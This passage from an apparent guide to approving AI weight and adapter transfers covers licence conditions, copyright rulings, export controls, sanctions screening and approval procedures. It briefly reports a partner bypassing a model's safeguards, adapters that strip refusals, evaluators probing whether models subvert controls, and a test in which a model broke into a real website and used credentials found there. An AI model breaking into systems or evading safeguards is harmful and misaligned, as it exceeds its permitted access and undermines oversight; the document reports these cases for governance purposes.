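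Much depends on what counts as "competing". An adapter that sorts invoices is unlikely to compete with a general chatbot, but one that makes an open model reason like the provider's model very likely does. An adapter between these two cases, such as a coding assistant for one company's software, needs a lawyer's review or a written answer from the provider.

These terms are a contract, so they bind whoever accepted them. A university that breaks them by training an adapter on a closed model's answers is in breach before it sends the adapter to anyone. Sending it makes the breach easier to discover and increases the damage the provider can claim. Even a recipient that never accepted the terms could face a claim if it knew about the breach, and a recipient with its own account at the same provider may have accepted them too. The sender should therefore disclose which model wrote the training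 examples. If they came from a restricted model and the adapter could compete with the provider's products, the sender needs the provider's permission or has to retrain on other data.

### Whether weights contain copies of the training works

If a model contains copies of protected works, every transfer of the model copies them again. In November 2025, two courts ruling within a week of each other disagreed on whether a model contains such copies.

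The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, reports that the judge accepted that an intangible thing, such as a model, can be an "article" under the law. But she found no infringing copy because, as Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) explains, training on the photographs had altered the weights, but the weights had never stored the images.

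In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that simple questions, such as one asking for a song's refrain, were enough to make the model reproduce the lyrics. The lyrics were too long and complex for this to be coincidence. The court held that they were "reproducibly fixed" (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025) in the model's parameters and that GEMA did not have to show where. Germany's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI because, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court found that the exception covers copying to prepare training data but not the training itself.

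The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls the two rulings a direct contradiction. They do disagree about what counts as a copy, since the Munich court accepted one that nobody could locate in the weights. But the evidence also differed, because GEMA showed that the model could reproduce particular works on request, while the London court found that Stable Diffusion stored none. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* adds that supplying a model in the UK could still infringe if someone shows that it stores or reproduces protected images.

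In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question the judge said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists that appeal as pending. OpenAI also decided to appeal the Munich ruling, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

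For both countries, a sender can use the completion test for personal data in an adapter to check for lyrics or articles as well. A model that completes a protected text is risky to send to Germany, and the result would also be useful evidence for a claimant in London.

### Who owns the weights

No court has settled whether copyright protects the weights themselves. US copyright requires a human author, and an automatic process sets the weights' values. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that this strongly suggests weights fall outside copyright, and that their functional nature makes protection even more doubtful. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings could make the trainer an author.

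Open-source licences are permissions under copyright. If weights have no copyright, their owner must rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Meta and Google both state that using their models counts as agreement, but Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been sceptical of terms that users never had to accept. An organisation that wants enforceable conditions on its own weights should get a signature from each recipient.

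Unpublished weights can also be a trade secret. Both US and EU law require that the information have commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A careless transfer can end this protection. If a company emails an adapter to a university without a confidentiality agreement and a student there posts it online, the company would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps, and once the file is widely known, it is no longer secret. A confidentiality agreement that lasts only two years can cause the same problem after it expires.

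Even a recipient who keeps the file private may be free to study it if no agreement restricts this. Trade secret law generally allows people to take apart something they own. legallayer argues that this reverse-engineering defence is much weaker for customers of a hosted model, because they never own the model and have accepted conditions on its use. A company that sends a copy without conditions gives up that advantage. Access records, encryption and non-transferable marks help show that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the model secret.

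Publishing weights ends trade secret protection for them. If copyright does not protect them either, the developer can restrict how people use the downloaded weights only by contract.

### How often licences go wrong

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from datasets to models to applications, using records of 1.6 million models and about 136,000 GitHub projects. They call the loss of licence conditions along the way licence drift. By their rules, 17.5% of the links from a dataset to a model broke the dataset's licence, and 35.5% of the links from a model to an application broke the model's licence. Developers could have fixed 86.4% of the application conflicts by choosing another licence.

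The 35.5% rate depends heavily on the interpretation of licences written for AI models, such as Llama's. Projects that used such a model under a permissive licence made up 84.9% of the violations, and without them the rate would be about 5%. A European Commission compatibility table that does not account for these licences gave 3.2%. Many of the projects may also contain only a line of code that downloads the model, so it is debatable whether they pass on a copy. The study is therefore stronger evidence that licence conditions stop being visible to later users than that a third of projects would lose in court.

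A simpler problem with permissive licences is that the licence text is often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, checked the files themselves. Of the models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (a similar licence), 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of GitHub applications. Recipients cannot pass on a notice they never received, so the sender should add the licence file before delivery.

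The group's July 2026 study, *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% passed through at least one artefact with no declared licence. Where every link had a known licence, permissive terms were kept to the end 95.1% of the time, but no category with stronger conditions was kept more than 7% of the time. Jewitt and colleagues could trace only models with declared training data, whose developers may be more or less careful than others, and they compared licence labels rather than full legal terms. Even so, a restrictive licence at the start of a chain offers little assurance that anyone at the end knows about it.

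### A company asks for a non-commercial adapter

Suppose a fictional university has trained an adapter that makes Gemma 2 9B better at refusing harmful requests. A company wants to use it in a paid customer-service product. The adapter has passed the uplift assessment, and the reviewer traces four links:

| Link | Terms | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Google's Gemma terms | Allows the transfer if the university meets the conditions |
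| 8,000 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset | CC BY-NC 4.0, a non-commercial licence | Conflicts with a paid product |
| 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | CC BY-NC 4.0; an OpenAI model wrote the answers | Same conflict, plus OpenAI's terms on outputs |
| Training code | Apache 2.0 | No obstacle |

The base model's restrictions are manageable. The university would send the agreement, the notice file and a statement of its changes, and would put Google's use limits in its contract with the company.

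The data is the main obstacle. Creative Commons licences do not restrict anything that copyright law already allows, so the non-commercial condition may not apply to the adapter if training on the examples needed no permission and the adapter contains none of their text. But whether training needs permission varies by country, and the company would have to test whether the adapter contains the text. The Munich ruling would count against the company if the adapter could recite the examples. In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues treat this kind of conflict as "baked into the model itself", so putting a new licence on the adapter would not remove it.

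The university could ask the makers of both datasets for commercial permission, but it would still have to resolve OpenAI's terms. Letting the company test the adapter "for research" would hardly help, since a test before a purchase is arguably commercial. The safest answer is to refuse to send this adapter and offer to train another on data that allows commercial use. The code is reusable, and retraining a 9-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples takes little compute. If the university moves to Gemma 4 at the same time, Apache 2.0 replaces Google's older conditions. The new adapter would need its own tests, including the uplift assessment.

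### Why a permissive licence does not lift a non-transferable mark

An organisation can decide to keep a file and mark it non-transferable even when the licence permits sharing. A licence is permission from the people who hold rights in the material, and Apache 2.0 and MIT allow a holder to pass on copies without requiring it to. For example, an adapter that removes the refusals of an Apache-licensed Qwen model can be legal to share, but the organisation must still keep it if it is marked non-transferable.

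The word "non-transferable" also appears in Meta's Llama licences, where it describes the licence and not the model. A company cannot transfer its licence to someone else, but the same sentence allows it to distribute Llama. A reviewer who searches for the word could wrongly conclude that every Llama adapter is barred.

The register should hold the licence and the mark in separate fields, and release software should check the mark first. Staff should not keep permissive licence files for their own changes in folders that hold marked artefacts. If a marked artefact leaked along with an Apache licence in the organisation's name, people who found it could reasonably believe they were free to pass it on.

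## Checking export controls

Permission from every rights holder does not settle whether an artefact may cross a border. Export controls are laws under which a government requires a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. Governments wrote them for things like machine tools and encryption and have only recently tried to apply them to AI models, so parts of the law are unsettled. The reviewer asks five questions in order:

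| Question | What to find out |
|---|---|
| What is the item? | Whether a control list names it, going by its training compute, size, skills or data |
| Where is it going? | The country of every machine that will store a copy, including backups |
| Who will see it? | The citizenship and residence of each person who will hold it, and who owns the recipient |
| For what use? | Any military, intelligence or weapons purpose |
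| Is it already public? | Whether anyone can download this exact file |

If the weights are already public, the export-control check usually ends there, because American, Chinese and European rules largely exempt public technology. But the exact file being transferred must be public. An unpublished adapter still needs to be checked, even if it was trained on a public model such as Llama 3.3 70B.

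More than one country's export rules can apply to the same transfer. Weights that came from the United States can stay under American rules after they reach Munich, and sending them on to Mumbai is then a "reexport" that may need its own licence.

For the first question, the reviewer often needs the number of training operations, because both an American rule of 2025 and a Chinese draft of 2026 draw a line at 10^26. A standard estimate is

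C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. Training an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens adds about 2 × 10^18 at most. No adapter would come near the line on its own, so the reviewer should add the base model's operations, at least when the two are merged.

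### Export, deemed export and release

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main US export rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Sending controlled weights out of the country is an export, whether on a disk, by email or by copying them to a server in Dublin.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as an export to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. Whether the release needs a licence depends on the item and the country.

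"Release" covers less than the word suggests. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A foreign administrator who can reach an encrypted checkpoint but has no key has probably received nothing. That changes if the administrator decrypts and loads the checkpoint, because Harvard Law Review considers access to weights probably a release. The key service's records will show whether the administrator decrypted it.

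### Material that is already public

American export controls do not apply to technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting a file on an ordinary download page qualifies, but sharing it only with approved applicants who promise not to pass it on probably does not. Llama 4's terms are in between, because anyone who passes on a copy has to include Meta's conditions. A reviewer who relies on the exclusion for a model like that should write down why.

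A related exclusion covers technology from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Universities depend on it to let foreign students work in their laboratories without licences. A research group that marks an adapter non-transferable has forbidden its members to release it, so the group can't easily claim that it intends to publish the adapter. A foreign student's access to a marked file therefore needs a separate check.

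### Screening the recipient for sanctions

Unlike export controls, which mostly depend on the item, sanctions depend on who receives it. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main list of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has separate lists of recipients who need a licence, and the EU and the UK have their own lists. The reviewer compares the recipient's current and former names, address and owners with each list. Repeating the check on the day of delivery is worthwhile because governments add names without warning.

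OFAC blocks any organisation in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, even if the organisation itself is not on a sanctions list, so ownership is easy to miss. If one blocked shareholder owns 30% of a start-up and another owns 25%, they own 55% together, and the start-up is blocked.

Sanctions can still apply when a developer offers hosted access instead of weights. OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover certain "cloud-based services", as the Harvard Law Review notes. The statute behind many American sanctions exempts "informational materials", but it is debatable whether a model qualifies.

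### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 to the American control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025), the rule barred the transfer of these weights to "non-trusted actors" but did not apply to open-source models. A senior official said at the time that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's.

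The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". An announcement does not itself change the regulations, so a reviewer should still look up 4E091 in the current text.

Model weights have no entry of their own, so most probably fall into EAR99, the residual class for items that no entry names. EAR99 items can usually be exported without a licence unless the destination is under embargo, the recipient is on a restricted-party list or the use is prohibited. However, a model built for a controlled purpose, such as developing intrusion software, may fall under another entry. Prompt logs can too, because the regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, and a transcript from a cybersecurity test could contain such information.

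### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that, by the company's account, ordered it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it cannot reliably sort its users by nationality.

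The letter imposed an "is informed" requirement, which lets BIS tell a single company that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. BIS had earlier used such requirements to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter restricted foreign nationals of every country. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

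David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that a tester had found a narrow method that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

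Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating an AI model as a controlled item and treating access to one as an export are both novel. The law firm also reports that the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners. The department lifted the requirement on June 30. A week later, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心), listed the withdrawal among its American news.

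The episode gives anyone who holds weights a reason to prepare. A company may be unable to tell which of its millions of users are foreign, but perhaps only fifty people hold its weights. If it keeps a current record of those people's citizenship and residence, it can obey a similar letter on a Friday evening without locking everyone out.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce had to stretch the word "release" to cover hosted access. A person who uses Claude through a website sees its answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

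The government's best reply is probably that models can be copied through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing to its own models. But a close precedent, discussed in the Harvard Law Review, weakens that reply. Programs exist as source code, which people write, and object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. By the same reasoning, answering a prompt should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

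Rozenshtein suggests a second theory, that a model's answer could count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Because the user receives the answer, this theory avoids the problem with "release", but it supports a narrower order than the one Commerce sent. The letter named the two models but did not identify any kind of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

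Handing over weights is a clearer case because the recipient gets the technology itself and can run it without the sender. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. One doubt is whether weights are technology or a kind of object code, since they too are numbers that a computer uses and people can't read. The 2025 rule listed them under 4E091, where the E stands for technology (a D would have meant software), so the deemed-export rule covered them. Now that the 2025 rule is gone, a company could argue that weights are object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. This would help only with foreign colleagues inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

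On June 23, 2026, Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington over the June order. Because Commerce withdrew the order a week later, the government can argue that nothing is left to decide. The company can answer that Commerce might send another letter at any time. Anyone who wants to rely on either reading of "release" should first check the case and any later rule changes. A company that receives such a letter would be unwise to ignore it just because the legal theory looks weak.

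### China's Announcement No. 48

China controls technology exports partly through a catalogue with two sections. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates the catalogue, says one section lists technologies that may not be exported under any circumstances, and the other, which is much longer, lists technologies whose export is restricted. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026) contains the draft and requires exporters to register transfers of the same technologies while it is pending.

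The registration duty took effect that day. An exporter has to file in the commerce ministry's online system before it does any of these things with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership of it abroad, for example by assigning the intellectual property;
- licenses technology located in China for use abroad;
- comes under a change that makes a foreign entity the technology's owner or actual controller.

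The ministry can also require registration in other cases. The registration form covers the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The requirement also applies to exports that were in progress on October 16. The exporter has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

Under the draft, model weights would come under control if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the global top ten. The parameter limit covers some models that the limit on training operations misses. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small part of the network, and only the active parameters count in the estimate of training operations. A model with 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, would need over 330 trillion tokens of training to reach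 10^26 operations. The ranking test is the hardest to apply because a model can enter or leave the top ten while its weights stay the same. The reviewer should record the model's ranking on the day of the transfer.

Export controls can depend on what a model does and what it was trained on, as well as its size. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. A small adapter that teaches a public model to find vulnerabilities might therefore be controlled even though it is far below every size limit. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. To apply that ban, the reviewer has to know what is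 in a model's training set.

MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to journalists, explains how the ministry would treat hosting. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API (a connection for other programs), a website, an app or subscription software is not. This roughly follows the line between custody and access, except that the ministry also does not count "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device as an export, although a phone that runs a model stores its weights. The answers do not define "lightweight", so a company that wants to ship a compressed version of a restricted model should ask the ministry first.

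The draft also makes allowances for open source. Companies that release a model openly or install it in computing centres they own and run abroad would get automatic licences, which the ministry says it would issue almost immediately after they file. The ministry also plans to exclude from the controls technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use. The announcement shows that the filing process works, but because foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, it is little evidence of how the ministry would treat a more sensitive request.

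The policy may still tighten. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites July reports that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would go further than the draft, which does not restrict access.

Public comments on the draft closed on November 15. Interim registration applies until the revised catalogue takes effect, after which restricted technologies require licensing instead. Before each transfer from China, the reviewer must therefore check whether the ministries have issued a final version and whether its thresholds match the draft's. The reviewer should also consult China's two dual-use control lists, which CSET lists as separate documents.

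### EU and UK rules

The EU and the UK control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Both treat an email or an upload as an export when it takes controlled technology out of their territory. The EU definition expressly includes making controlled technology available electronically to someone outside the Union, so putting a controlled file in a shared folder that a colleague in Singapore can open counts as an export. Most dual-use items can move freely between EU countries.

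Neither regime was designed for model weights. A model is more likely to be controlled because of what it was made to do, such as designing a listed weapon component, than because of its size. Even an unlisted item can need a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities say, that it may be for weapons of mass destruction or, in some destinations, for military use. Both regimes exclude most technology in the public domain, and under both, copyright restrictions do not take technology out of the public domain, so a Llama-style licence is less of a concern than under the American wording.

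The EU and the UK have no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. A French laboratory can usually show a file to an Indian colleague in Paris, but it needs to check export controls again before that colleague opens the same file from Bangalore.

### Three transfers under American and Chinese rules

The table compares the requirements that a laboratory in California and one in Beijing would each face for an unreleased model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It assumes that the Chinese model is in the restricted section, not the prohibited one.

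| Transfer | Laboratory in California | Laboratory in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign colleague opens a checkpoint in the office | Probably a deemed export; a licence is needed only if the item is controlled for that person's country or a letter requires one | Nothing crosses the border, so none of the three listed triggers clearly applies |
| The weights go to a data centre abroad | An export; check the item, the country and the operator | Register now; under the draft, an automatic licence for the company's own centre and an ordinary one for most others |
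| The company publishes the weights | Outside the controls once public without restrictions | Register now; under the draft, an automatic licence before release |

In the first case, whether the US requires a licence can change overnight. With no entry for weights on the control list, a Canadian researcher in California can probably open the checkpoint without a licence, but would have needed one under a letter like June's. In Beijing, the catalogue applies only when technology leaves China, but China's separate Export Control Law also covers supplying dual-use items to foreign individuals anywhere. If a dual-use list named the model, the colleague's nationality would matter there too. Under either system, a checkpoint opened on a laptop during a trip home has left the country.

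Under American rules, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption, the keys stay with people entitled to them and nobody intentionally stores it in certain countries, such as China or Russia. An encrypted backup in a Dublin data centre can meet those conditions, but a model has to be decrypted to answer prompts there, so the exception no longer applies. The Beijing laboratory may doubt whether it has to register a transfer to its own overseas servers, since it neither sells the technology nor licenses it to an outsider. Registering is still sensible if a foreign subsidiary will run the model, because that looks like licensing it for use abroad.

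Timing matters most in the third case. If the California laboratory sends a copy to a hosting partner in India two weeks before publication, that copy is an ordinary export of an unpublished file. The published-material exclusion covers the public release but not the early copy. The Beijing laboratory also has to file before releasing a new model, because the exclusion for public technology applies only to what is already public.

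### Whether licensing weights restricts speech

Critics argue that requiring a licence to publish weights violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician at Berkeley, to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled in 1999 that this was an unlawful prior restraint, a ban imposed before the speech occurs. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeal court, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

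Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. The court in Junger compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. Nobody reads the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model that way, and no human wrote them. Supporters of the speech claim can reply that researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and that readers may be unable to check a paper published without them. The government would answer that it wants to regulate what a model does, not what its developer says. American courts generally allow more regulation of function than of content, provided the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

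The claim is strongest against a rule that would stop a researcher from publishing weights for everyone, and weak against one that covers a confidential copy for a commercial partner. Its strength also depends on how the licensing works, because courts distrust permits that officials can refuse without clear standards or prompt review. Rozenshtein calls the June letter "standardless", and it is more open to challenge on that point than the 2025 rule, which at least included a public threshold and an exemption for open models. The published-material exclusion reduces the conflict further, which may be one reason no court has had to resolve it for weights.

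The speech argument has a counterpart in sanctions law. Harvard Law Review reports a challenge to the June order on the grounds that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". If courts accepted this argument, the government would be less able to use its sanctions power in place of export controls.

### Whether controls still work after publication

A more practical objection is that no licence can bring back a published file. Khawam (2026) accepts this in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware is the obvious chokepoint because the largest models need so much of it. Rozenshtein notes that export law has been applied to AI almost entirely through chip controls. AsiaOne credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding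 ways around them.

Chip controls do little to restrict small models and their adapters. The only real point of control for these is the developer's decision before release, and American export law rarely applies to that decision because it excludes published material. China's draft does apply, but under it a licence would be granted almost automatically. Neither system would reliably stop a laboratory from publishing an adapter that removes a public model's refusals, so the organisation has to rely on its own non-transferable mark to prevent this.

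Critics add that controlling one country's weights is pointless when another country publishes equally capable ones. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier, so withholding a frontier model's weights probably denies others its general abilities for months rather than years. A licence requirement is most useful for a model with a specialised skill that no public model has.

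## Approving a transfer, carrying it out and following it up

The checks on uplift, licences and exports show whether the organisation may send the artefact and how much danger a copy would add. If a request passes them, someone must still judge whether the recipient needs a copy and can protect it.

### The request form

| Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which artefact? | The register entry and hash, not a project nickname |
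| Who will hold it? | Every person by name, with employer, citizenship and residence |
| What will they do with it? | One project, with the result they hope to reach |
| Why would less not do? | The step in the work that needs the file itself |
| Where will they keep it? | The machine, its administrators and its outside connections |
| For how long? | An end date and a method of deletion |
| Who inside the organisation supports it? | A named sponsor, with any interest in the outcome |

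The sponsor is an employee who knows the project and stays in touch with the recipient until the copy is gone.

In security plans from October 2024, Anthropic proposed to judge partners who wanted adjusted safeguards on their trustworthiness and on the benefit of their planned work. Reviewers need to assess these separately, because a reputable university can have a weak reason for wanting a file, and a valuable project can run on a poorly maintained server.

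The organisation should write down its criteria before the first request arrives, partly because it is easier to refuse a friend under an existing rule. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, describe companies' access decisions as often ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's framework at the time referred to restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for deciding who was trusted. Kembery and Reed want companies to commit in advance to the conditions for granting and revoking access.

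### Who decides

| Level or status | Who approves a transfer |
|---|---|
| Open or Internal | The owner's manager, joined by a security reviewer for a first publication |
| Restricted | A department head and a security reviewer |
| Critical | The chief executive and the head of safety, who then inform the board |
| Non-transferable, exceptions possible | The heads of safety and security |
| Non-transferable, no exceptions | Nobody |

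Neither the requester, the sponsor nor anyone who reports to either of them may approve the request. They see the benefit of the transfer directly, but most of the harm from a mistake would fall on strangers. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) raises a similar concern about companies, which may lack the incentive to govern access responsibly when doing so conflicts with their duties to investors.

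Two people should act together whenever a mistake would be severe or impossible to reverse. That covers every copy of a Restricted or Critical artefact, every exception to a mark and every first publication. How much the second person adds depends on how independently the two of them think. If each wrongly approves a bad request with probability p, the chance that both do is

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

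where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With p = 0.1, two independent reviewers let through 1 bad request in 100. If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because both read the same summary or one usually defers to the other, they let through 5.5 in 100. The second approver should therefore read the evidence and write down a view before seeing the first approver's.

### Release decisions at four developers

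Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. They then send the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case rests largely on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Smaller organisations could copy this rule by sending a request to a more senior approver when it depends on the argument that an equivalent model is already public, because that is the easiest argument for a requester to make.

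Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a new version of the framework was coming. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

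Google DeepMind leaves approval to internal governance bodies, and the February 2025 version of its framework gave the company's AGI Safety Council as an example. Under Meta's framework from the same month, senior decision-makers make the final decision, and a model rated high risk would stay within a core research team.

These frameworks deal mainly with releasing whole models to users and offer little guidance on a university's request for a research adapter. The nearest provision is probably the Anthropic officer's duty to review major contracts, but few adapter transfers would involve such a contract.

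### Choosing between refusal and publication

| Outcome | What the recipient gets | What the sender can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Reasons, and a date for a new look | Everything |
| Hosted access | Answers, and sometimes reasoning or fine-tuning | All future use |
| On-site work | Use of the files on the sender's machines | All future use |
| Conditional copy | The file, under signed terms | Whatever the recipient agrees to undo |
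| Publication | The file | The sender's own distribution |

A refusal can be temporary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The reasons for a refusal also matter. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the previous version, which was also restricted to selected American organisations, and Ticong found no explanation for the difference.

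Hosted access can give testers much more than a chat window. OpenAI has given outside testers secure access to early checkpoints and to models with fewer safeguards, and has let several of them read the models' raw reasoning. On-site work goes further than this. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.

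The approver should pick the first outcome in the table that meets the need, because the sender can widen access later but can't recall a copy. Where the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a sustained trial through a closely monitored interface. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of holders. If each of ten holders independently has a 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

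But senders tend to underestimate the need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo's own pilot with OpenAI may provide too little access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI narrowed the work, and that other researchers think the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but judges that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

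If the requester can't answer its question with the access it is given, both sides waste time and outsiders may be falsely reassured. Before deciding, the approver should ask the requester which conclusions it could still reach under each outcome, and record the reply.

### Delivering a copy

1. The sender checks the recipient's security.
2. Both sides sign an agreement.
3. The sender signs the file digitally and encrypts it.
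4. The sender transmits the encrypted file without the key.
5. The recipient computes the hash of what arrived and reports it.
6. If the hash matches, the sender supplies the key by another route.
7. The recipient decrypts the file, verifies the signature and returns a receipt.
8. The sender enters the new copy and its review date in the register.

For the first step, a demonstration is better evidence than a questionnaire. A sender can ask to see that the machine fails to connect to an outside address. OpenAI describes an outside cybersecurity test in which the models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials there. The people who set up that test would presumably have answered "no" on a form that asked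 about outside connections.

The agreement should cover at least these points:

- **Use.** It names the project and the people, and states whether they may fine-tune the artefact or merge it.
- **Onward sharing.** The recipient may not pass on the artefact or anything that contains it. New team members need a written amendment.
- **Findings.** The sender may protect secrets but may not suppress bad news. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
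- **Incidents.** The recipient reports a suspected leak within 24 hours.
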